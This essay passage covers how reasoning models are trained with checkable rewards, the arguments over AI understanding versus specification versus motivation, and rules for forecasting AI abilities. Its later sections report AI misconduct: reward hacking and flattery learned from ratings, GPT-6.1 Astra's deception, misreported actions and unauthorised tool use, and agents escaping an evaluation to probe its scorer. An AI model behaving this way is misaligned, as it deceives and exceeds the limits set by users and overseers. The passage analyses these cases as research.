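The size of the adjustment depends on how a solution compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Some programs calculate the standard deviation differently, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice affects the estimate, but a positive advantage always means the attempt scored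 above the group's average.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A rare success on a hard problem therefore gets the strongest reinforcement. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems it can solve some of the time.

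Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more probable too. Over many problems this should mostly even out, because the steps that matter turn up in correct solutions more often than the detours do.

An older method used a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. The group average replaces that network. DeepSeek also limited how far a single update could shift the model's probabilities, and penalised the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

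### What R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers as the final one.

The chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had told the model to write more. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Longer reasoning and self-checking both address weaknesses that had caused errors in earlier models' arithmetic and plans.

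R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. Its training rewarded only correct answers and a basic format. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate.

Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites earlier work which found that such training mostly helps a model reach solutions it could already find occasionally. A model that goes from solving a problem once in eight attempts to solving it every time is far more useful, even though it has solved nothing new. Guo and colleagues partly agree, saying that the mathematics and code in the pre-training text gave their model plausible solutions to choose from.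 But even if training can only bring out solutions a model could already find, this may not limit the model much, because those solutions could include ones it would find only once in thousands of attempts.

### Why tact is harder to reward

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check millions of answers at low cost, without the boredom or susceptibility to flattery that can affect human graders. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method's usefulness depends on having a correct answer to check against. It is therefore less useful for tasks such as writing a condolence letter, which have no correct answer.

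Developers can train a second model to judge a model's replies, but the first model may then learn to produce replies that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided such judges for mathematics and code. For general requests, it trained one on 66,000 pairs of replies, using its DeepSeek-V3 model to decide which reply in each pair was better. It used this judge only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it risked reward hacking.

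A reliable check must also be quick to be useful in training. Testing a change to a large piece of software takes much longer than comparing two numbers, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3.

Scores from successive training stages show how separate the two kinds of skill can be. AlpacaEval is a test in which models reply to general requests and another model compares the replies.

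| Version | Main training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checkable rewards only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, first stage | Examples of conversational reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, second stage | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, third stage | Examples of reasoning, writing and other tasks | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Checkable rewards and the model judge together | 79.8% | 87.6% |

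In the second stage, the mathematics score rose by 15 points and the general score by about six. In the final stage, the general score rose by 25 points and the mathematics score by less than two. The final model had the best scores on both tests, so neither skill had to get worse for the other to improve. However, AlpacaEval uses a model to judge answers, and DeepSeek had just trained R1 to score well with another model judge.

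### Rubrics and simulated users

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, like a teacher's marking scheme. For the person whose dog died, it might give 3 points for acknowledging the loss, 2 for not rushing into practical advice and 1 for not inventing details about the dog. A reply that fails only the second criterion gets 4 points out of 6, or 0.67, which can replace the 1 or 0 in the group formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a right-or-wrong check as a rubric with one criterion.

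Rubrics can help in mathematics too. A check of only the final answer gives full reward to a correct answer reached by a faulty argument. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise the faulty steps. It also reports that combining checkable problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

A rubric solves only part of the problem for tact, though. Somebody has to choose the criteria, and a model usually has to grade replies against them. A criterion that suits most people may also be wrong for a particular person. For example, a dog owner who has heard only sympathy all day might prefer practical advice.

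*RLVER* (2025) replaces the rubric with a simulated user, whose mood is a number from 0 to 100. The number changes after every reply, and the reward is the final number divided by 100. The researchers call this a verifiable emotion reward because the simulation calculates the score by a fixed procedure and they can see how it changes. But they can verify only the simulated user's mood. If flattery raises that mood more than it should raise a real person's, the model will learn to flatter, as ChatGPT did after OpenAI trained it on users' thumbs-up ratings.

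### From school exams to research problems

AIME requires only a numerical answer, whereas the International Mathematical Olympiad requires complete proofs. In 2024 Google's systems solved four of the Olympiad's six problems, enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. RedNote, a social media company, scored 42 points with dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Huawei reported the same score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that score (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). RedNote said that companies received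 the problems after the contestants had finished, had a time limit and could not help their models.

An American investor, Deedy Das, then reported perfect scores for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. These results are less certain than those of the two Chinese entries. The olympiad's organisers graded those entries, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the solutions in Das's test, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

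Language models next improved at research mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

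The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. The corrections can explain only a little of the improvement. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% overall would be about 9% on the rest.

### Task horizons

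Most real work takes longer than a test question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, because its current tasks do not measure longer horizons reliably.

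A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person two working days, and someone has to check which ones it failed. The horizon therefore doesn't show that the model can replace a person for two days. METR's tasks are also mostly programming and similar technical work that a computer can score, which suits verifiable rewards. Results on these tasks give little information about a job that depends on keeping a difficult client happy.

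### Whether social skill kept up

Developers have limited staff and computing power, so more work on mathematics could mean less on conversation. In 2024, OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous replies from o1-preview and GPT-4o. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. The newsletter article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing".

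OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar trade-off in January 2026. Users had complained that GPT-5.2's prose was harder to read than that of earlier models, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). Altman told developers that OpenAI had "screwed that up" after putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and promised that later versions would write better. His account suggests that the problem came from OpenAI's priorities rather than a technical conflict between the skills, though good prose is only part of being good with people.

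Tests of theory of mind give mixed results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three such tests. The reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts in every comparison on a broad test of beliefs, desires and emotions, but lost every comparison on a test based on conversations. Results varied on the third test, about what one character thinks another thinks. OpenAI's o3 did worse on this test when it reasoned more, falling from 84% at the lowest setting to 69% at the highest.

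Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and code doesn't fully carry over to social reasoning. But they limited most replies to 2,048 tokens, and many of DeepSeek-R1's errors came in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the same length. Some models may have reached the limit before finishing. That would fit another result, in which a small Qwen model's score rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

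de Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable result with a smaller set of tests. They gave Claude altered versions of classic stories, with its reasoning switched on and off. By their scoring, it averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without. They think that reasoning made it more reliable at finding answers already within its reach, and did not give it a new way of understanding people.

The reverse trade-off is also in dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained for warmth became less accurate, and *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) examines whether the cause is warmth itself, a manner that stays warm in every situation, or the side effects of any further training. To separate these possible causes, the researchers also trained models on the same data without the change in tone.

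None of this evidence shows a general fall in social skill, and AI's success against expert persuaders in June 2026 suggests otherwise. But scores on social tests haven't risen as steeply as those in mathematics, and most of the theory-of-mind results are for models from 2025 or earlier. High scores on such tests also don't guarantee good replies, as GPT-5's results in the comparison by Lv and colleagues showed.

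### Neither the logical robot nor its opposite

The leading models of 2026 are strong at mathematics, and they also converse well and respond suitably to feelings. They fit neither the image of the cold logical robot nor its inversion, whose claim that language models are weak at mathematics is out of date. The closest fictional match is probably still Samantha in *Her*, although nobody has shown that language models have her feelings.

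The models' abilities are still uneven. In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at problems for schoolchildren, or write a confident summary of a book that doesn't exist. She quotes Sutskever's autumn 2025 remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Her evidence on school problems, in which an irrelevant remark about small kiwis leads models to the wrong answer, comes from tests published in 2025, and the best current models may no longer make that mistake.

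Her argument about benchmarks is harder to dismiss. A high score may partly reflect memorization, since GPT-4 did far better on programming problems published before its training data ended than on later ones. She also cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. Training on checkable answers makes this problem worse, because tasks with an automatic check are the easiest to train on and to test. The best-known scores therefore tend to come from the areas where models have improved most.

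Some of the remaining errors involve very simple situations. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. The flower is in plain sight, so Adu should notice it when he comes back. All four reasoning models tested, including GPT-5, got this kind of story wrong. Claude labeled the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest.

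## The expectation that a machine would miss what people mean

A powerful, logical robot could be dangerous even if it obeyed every order, because it might follow the literal words and miss what the person meant. Nomad did this in *Star Trek*, and Asimov built many plots on robots whose rules had effects that nobody wanted. People who worried about real AI told similar stories. Then chatbots proved good at understanding what people mean. Someone who asks for a way to kill two hours at an airport gets suggestions about bookshops and cafés. By 2023 some people thought that language models had undermined a central argument about the danger of AI. Those who had made the argument replied that they had never claimed AI would fail to understand what people mean.

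### The Outcome Pump

The best-known of these stories comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't accept English, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

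The Pump's owner decides how likely it is to keep each kind of future and how likely it is to start again. The chance of ending up with a particular outcome is then proportional to

ordinary probability of the outcome × probability that the Pump keeps it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of carrying her 20 metres from the centre, and that an explosion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of throwing her 200 metres. If the Pump keeps one in a million of the rescue futures and one in a thousand of the explosion futures, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. The more strongly the device selects for distance, the more it favours outcomes that a person would never have considered.

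The owner can forbid explosions, but then the mother may fall from a window and break her neck. She should also be alive, unburnt and preferably not terrified, and it matters whether the family dog dies in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A human rescuer doesn't need these conditions spelled out, because they wouldn't think of blowing up the building.

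The Pump understands nothing, so it can't misunderstand the wish. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that AI would struggle to understand or predict human values. He said it was about how complex those values are, which matters because developers would have to get an AI to want them. One later reviewer on the forum LessWrong found this explanation implausible and still read the story as a parable about AI. The essay's wording supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point, since he made the device mindless on purpose. But the essay is also about genies and how to make a safe one, so readers understandably pictured a clever machine with no common sense.

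### Smiles and happiness

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to AI. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for a case in which an AI achieves its goal in a way its programmers didn't foresee and wouldn't want. An AI told to make people smile might take control of their facial muscles, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, even a minor error in the goal could be disastrous, because the AI would be far more powerful than anyone trying to correct it.

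Bostrom considers the objection that such an intelligent machine would know what its programmers had meant, and he agrees that it "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide *Superintelligence 12* shortens his answer to "Yes, it knows". But the machine's goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind.

Bostrom expected that it would be hard to state the goal. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and memory locations. The same difficulty had held up programmers since Turing's time.

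### Three ways to get the wrong result

These arguments contain three separate claims about advanced AI, which people often run together:

- **Understanding:** the machine won't know what people value or what they mean by a request.
- **Specification:** people will find it hard to turn what they value into a goal for the machine.
- **Motivation:** the machine will know what people want and won't act on it.

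Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to clear their inbox by Monday. An assistant that lacks understanding might delete everything because it takes "clear" to mean "empty". In a failure of specification, a second assistant might know that the owner wants the important messages answered, but delete them anyway because its developers rewarded it for reducing the number of unread messages. A third might have had sensible rewards but still learned to make the inbox look finished, for example by hiding messages that are hard to answer.

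Bostrom and Yudkowsky both made the claim about specification, and Bostrom explicitly rejected the claim about understanding, at least for a superintelligence. The distinction was familiar before modern chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI Aligning Goals* (2017) listed getting AI to learn human goals and getting it to adopt them as separate problems. In an older online discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a participant drew the same distinction when explaining Yudkowsky's view, saying that an AI programmed to make people happy would understand their protests about being drugged, but "it just won't care".

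Defenders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) often cite "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who worked there. Much of the essay is about how to specify an AI's goal, although its title suggests that it is only about motivation. Bensinger points out that programmers have to write the goal for an early, simple version of the AI, when neither they nor the program fully understands human values. The later, much cleverer version may understand those values perfectly and still pursue the goal it was given, even if that goal is wrong. Telling the early version to become good once it is clever enough doesn't help, because somebody has to define "good" in code first.

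### Barnett's argument

Bensinger's argument depends on a usable understanding of human values arriving too late to help anyone write the goal. With language models, that understanding came first, which is the basis of Barnett's case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (LessWrong, October 2023).

Matthew Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. He was concerned with what they called the value identification problem. His version of the problem would be solved by an explicit function that takes a description of any outcome and judges how good it is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie about them or refuse to answer.

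Barnett argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to providing a function that judges whether outcomes are good. It usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and it did what users meant even when that differed from what they literally said. He thought developers could soon use a more advanced model's judgments of outcomes as the function. This would give them a suitable objective for an AI, though they would still have to make the AI care about it.

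Barnett quoted a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then MIRI's leader, to show that the institute had expected this part to be hard. Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about. Soares had also written in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

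This is good evidence that MIRI's researchers expected specification to be difficult, but not hopeless. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compared human intentions to pictures of cats. Nobody can write a rule that identifies a cat, but a program can learn to recognize one from examples, and the agenda suggested that a machine might learn values in the same way.

They were more clearly wrong about timing. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The remark was about how quickly AI might advance from one to the other. His reply suggests that he expected a machine to understand English only shortly before it became too powerful to control,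 but it doesn't show that he considered language the main obstacle to safety.

### The replies

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought it would be much harder to shape the machine's preferences, especially because human values are complex and developers would have to get that complexity into them. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the design if anyone could build one but are no reason to expect success.

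Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had mostly refuted a claim Barnett had never made. He was right, as his post had explicitly denied that MIRI expected AI to fail to understand human values. A year later, he said he had worded the post carelessly and restated his main point in terms of behaviour. He argued that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, so the old picture of an AI that rigidly follows a flawed goal doesn't describe them well.

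The more productive part of the discussion was about whether a good judge of values is useful. One commenter summarised Barnett's idea as a short program that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Another objected that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody would think this made AI safe. A third thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would be slower and less intelligent than a superintelligence and would know little about the decision, while developers could build a language model into the system and give it the same information.

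Another exchange was about why a machine might learn facts more easily than the right preferences. A machine with false beliefs about chemistry or psychology makes bad predictions, and "reality 'bites back'", as one commenter put it. A machine with bad preferences can still be excellent at chemistry. The reply was that developers decide what training punishes. If half of the examples test whether the model behaves well, training penalises bad behaviour as much as bad predictions. This holds for any behaviour the developers can recognise, but a machine with other aims could behave well throughout training because doing so served those aims, and the examples would not distinguish it from a machine that shared its developers' aims.

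One commenter asked what evidence would show whether a model cares about people's wishes or merely predicts them. The complaint is fair, since "it only predicts" is easy to say about any good behaviour. Vojta Kovarik, who mostly sided with MIRI, offered a more testable position. He was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences, but he thought the difficulty was making powerful AI care robustly, so that it has no competing aims, behaves well in new situations and doesn't fail when people push it much harder towards a goal. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, build models that users couldn't trick into ignoring their rules.

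### Understanding and specification since 2023

The expectation that machines would miss what people mean has clearly proved wrong for everyday requests. Models outscored people on tests about social situations, and millions of people get useful help from chatbots without stating every condition. Models still make mistakes, such as when reasoning models overlooked a flower in plain sight, but these are scattered and don't amount to a general inability to grasp what people mean.

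Specifying what a machine should do has also become easier, because developers no longer have to define a considerate reply in code. A model can grade replies against a rubric instead, which is close to the function Barnett had in mind.

The risk of reward hacking remains, and it grows with the amount of searching. Suppose a judge is mistaken about one reply in 1,000 and gives a bad reply top marks. Someone who asks for a single reply will rarely be affected. If a program generates n replies and picks the one with the highest score, then, assuming the mistakes are independent,

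probability that the judge overrates at least one bad reply = 1 − 0.999^n

If one reply in 1,000 scores well by mistake, the chance of finding at least one is about 10% among 100 replies, 63% among 1,000 and over 99.9% among 10,000. Training doesn't literally pick one reply from a pile, but it also makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score well by mistake. The Outcome Pump, an imagined wish-granting machine, fails for the same reason. A measure that works well for ordinary cases becomes unreliable when something searches hard for the highest score. In another thought experiment, an AI told to make people smile seizes control of their facial muscles. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings was a milder, real example, and led ChatGPT to flatter people.

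A judge that matches an ordinary person may also be inadequate for decisions that no person has faced. Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could not have imagined and that don't fit human concepts well. He admits that he therefore can't give direct examples, which makes the argument hard to test. Yudkowsky's essay offers a partial example in the question of whether a frozen head is a person. Asking more people, or a model trained on what people write, won't necessarily produce a reliable answer.

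So language models have weakened the claim about specification a good deal for the tasks people give them now. They have weakened it much less for the kind of system Bostrom was writing about, one that searches far harder than people do or acts in situations outside human experience.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The inversion least affects the claim about motivation, that a machine could understand what people mean and still not be motivated to do it. MIRI's technical agenda illustrates this with contraception. People who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraceptives are wrong. They understand the process that made them but feel no duty to serve it. Better scores on tests of understanding can't refute the claim, because it already assumes that the machine understands.

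In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

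Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. But it had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A program can often check whether an agent finished a task, but it is harder to check whether the agent should have asked permission first. Training that mainly rewards completion could therefore encourage overreach, although OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

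In an earlier case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They were evidently capable of doing much that nobody had asked for in pursuit of a score.

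These cases don't look much like the broom in *Fantasia*, which had no idea that Mickey wanted a dry floor. But they don't prove that the models knew what people wanted and disregarded it. GPT-6.1 Astra may have misjudged how much freedom a user had given it, and an inaccurate report can be an ordinary mistake. A better test would describe the same actions to the model and ask whether the user had authorised them. If it reliably said no but took those actions anyway, a lack of understanding could not explain them. Neither account of GPT-6.1 Astra mentions such a comparison.

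The post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* estimates a 1 to 5% risk that pre-training alone could produce an agent with aims of its own. Its author lowered the estimate from 5 to 10% because networks trained only to predict text have remained predictors even as they have grown. According to the post, the main problem of this kind in practice has been models taking on harmful personas. Sydney's declaration of love is a familiar example of an unwanted persona, and it was easy to spot.

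Most models do what people ask most of the time, which is evidence against the bleakest version of the claim about motivation. But the failures at OpenAI occurred in some of the most capable systems yet built, and greater understanding did not prevent them. It may even make such failures harder to detect, because a model that can predict which actions a user would object to can also identify which ones to leave out of its report.

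## Rules for predicting which abilities a future AI will have

People who pictured a logical robot, or a machine that would take every request literally, rarely had a particular system in mind. They reasoned from general ideas about what is easy or hard for computers. Forecasters still do, and six such rules are common:

1. Human difficulty: AI will struggle with whatever people struggle with.
2. Moravec's paradox: what is hard for people will be easy for AI, and the reverse.
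3. Written rules: AI will first master tasks that somebody can spell out step by step.
4. Abundant data: AI will first master tasks with plenty of examples to learn from.
5. Automatic checks: AI will first master tasks that a program can mark.
6. Common factor: AI's abilities will rise together, so a system that gets better at one task will get better at the others.

The inversion is a good test of rules for predicting AI abilities, because a sound rule should have led someone in 2019 to expect machines that talked well but were bad at multiplication.

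### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec published the best-known rule, now called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, quotes the passage in his critique of the idea, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

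Moravec explained this by evolution. Large parts of the human brain deal with sensing and moving, and a billion years of evolution have made them so good that the work feels effortless. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that it seems difficult only because humans haven't had time to evolve to be good at it.

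Moravec's wording of his paradox covers perception and movement but not conversation, so a forecaster has to extend it. By his reasoning, conversation should be hard for machines, because people chat and comfort each other without much effort and social life is far older than algebra. Arithmetic should be easy for them, because it is a recent invention that most people do slowly and badly in their heads. A forecaster who relied on this reasoning would have expected the logical robot, but by 2023 language models were good at conversation and got long multiplications wrong.

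Computers are still superb at arithmetic, and a language model is a clumsy way of using one to do it, as Moravec's defenders can point out. But this means that the difficulty of a task depends partly on the machine's method, which Moravec's paradox leaves out.

### Specifying, imitating and checking

In *Verifiability*, a short text from November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy bases his rule for forecasters on how programs are made. In the 1980s, programmers wrote every program by hand, so to tell which jobs computers would change, he says, a forecaster should have looked at whether somebody could specify the work exactly, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers now set an objective and let training find a network that meets it, so he thinks forecasters should ask whether a program can verify the result.

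Karpathy says this kind of practice requires a system to be able to start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. A mathematics problem with a known answer meets all three conditions. Laundry does badly on the first two, because somebody has to crumple the shirt again before each attempt and a robot folds too slowly to make enough attempts. Consoling a person does even worse, because a grieving dog owner can't forget a clumsy reply so that the model can try again, and no program can reliably tell whether the reply helped.

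Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed a similar rule in 2025, when he worked at OpenAI. He holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he lists five properties that help:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one takes seconds.
- A computer can check many at once.
- The check closely tracks real quality.
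- It can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

A sudoku takes time to solve but only moments to check, whereas a diet of only bison and broccoli would take years to test, even though someone can propose it in moments.

Wei gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task that is about as hard to check as to do. This is true for a person who has only the numbers and a proposed answer, but an ordinary program does the sum instantly, so developers can produce as many marked exercises as they like. Arithmetic has always been close to ideal by Wei's standards, yet language models were bad at it for years. If a task can be checked automatically, a forecaster can conclude that a model could practise it, but developers still have to train the model on it.

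Conversation, by contrast, improved with hardly any automatic checking. Karpathy allows for this, saying that tasks without a check depend on imitation or on skills carrying over from elsewhere. The rule about abundant data follows from imitation's need for examples. According to Founder Collective, a venture capital firm, Wei also asks whether data is plentiful. The firm contrasts translation between the fifty most common languages, which it considers solved, with translation of Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and Canada with far fewer texts to learn from.

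This rule does account for the inversion. The web is full of condolences, apologies and advice, but long sums are rare.

This rule is harder to apply than it looks, because a forecaster would need to know which facts people leave out of their writing, as well as which subjects they write about. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* describes models that are extremely good at code and mathematics yet "stupid about whether you should walk 50 meters to a car wash". People write a lot about cars, but they rarely mention that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean.

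### Do abilities rise together?

If a single underlying ability determined a model's score on every test, a forecaster could give a new model a few tests and predict its scores on the rest. Epoch AI found something like this when it combined 39 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores predicted from the index match the real ones well.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and the listed benchmarks all had positive weights. A second, much weaker component distinguished models that were good at long tasks with software but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from the rest. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's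 Claude, hence the title.

"About half" leaves plenty of room for uneven abilities. Correlations between individual tests look stronger. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that tests spanning many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ in almost every ability. Similarly, reading ability and shoe size are correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

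The common factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. One component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend, but a decline is plausible because training on checkable answers raised some scores much faster than others.

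Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one analysis of language models found a single general factor and another found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world there is one ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve all of them. A leap in mathematics would be a sign of better tact to come in a deep world, but in a contingent one it would mean only that a company had spent money on mathematics. Epoch's author takes Claude's distinctive profile as weak evidence for the contingent view. Sam Altman's admission that GPT-5.2 wrote worse because OpenAI had concentrated on reasoning and coding also suggests that the abilities are separate.

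The inversion could hold even if a single common factor explained all the differences in ability between models, because the inversion is about how models compare with people. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at both consoling and multiplying, but it was still much better at consoling than at multiplying.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales to compare people with AI models because no single scale can rank both groups correctly. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but score near chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse.

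### The six rules against six cases

The table scores each rule by whether it would have led a forecaster to expect an ability early or late. For chess, image recognition and laundry, "early" and "late" are relative to the whole history of AI. For the other three abilities, they are relative to the history of language models working without tools, because the inversion is about language models.

| Rule | Chess | Image recognition | Consoling someone | Multi-digit arithmetic | Olympiad mathematics | Folding laundry |
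|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What happened* | *Early: 1997* | *Late: about 2012* | *Early: by 2023* | *Late: 2024–2025* | *Late: 2025* | *Late: still unreliable* |
| Human difficulty | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Moravec's paradox | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| Written rules | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fits |
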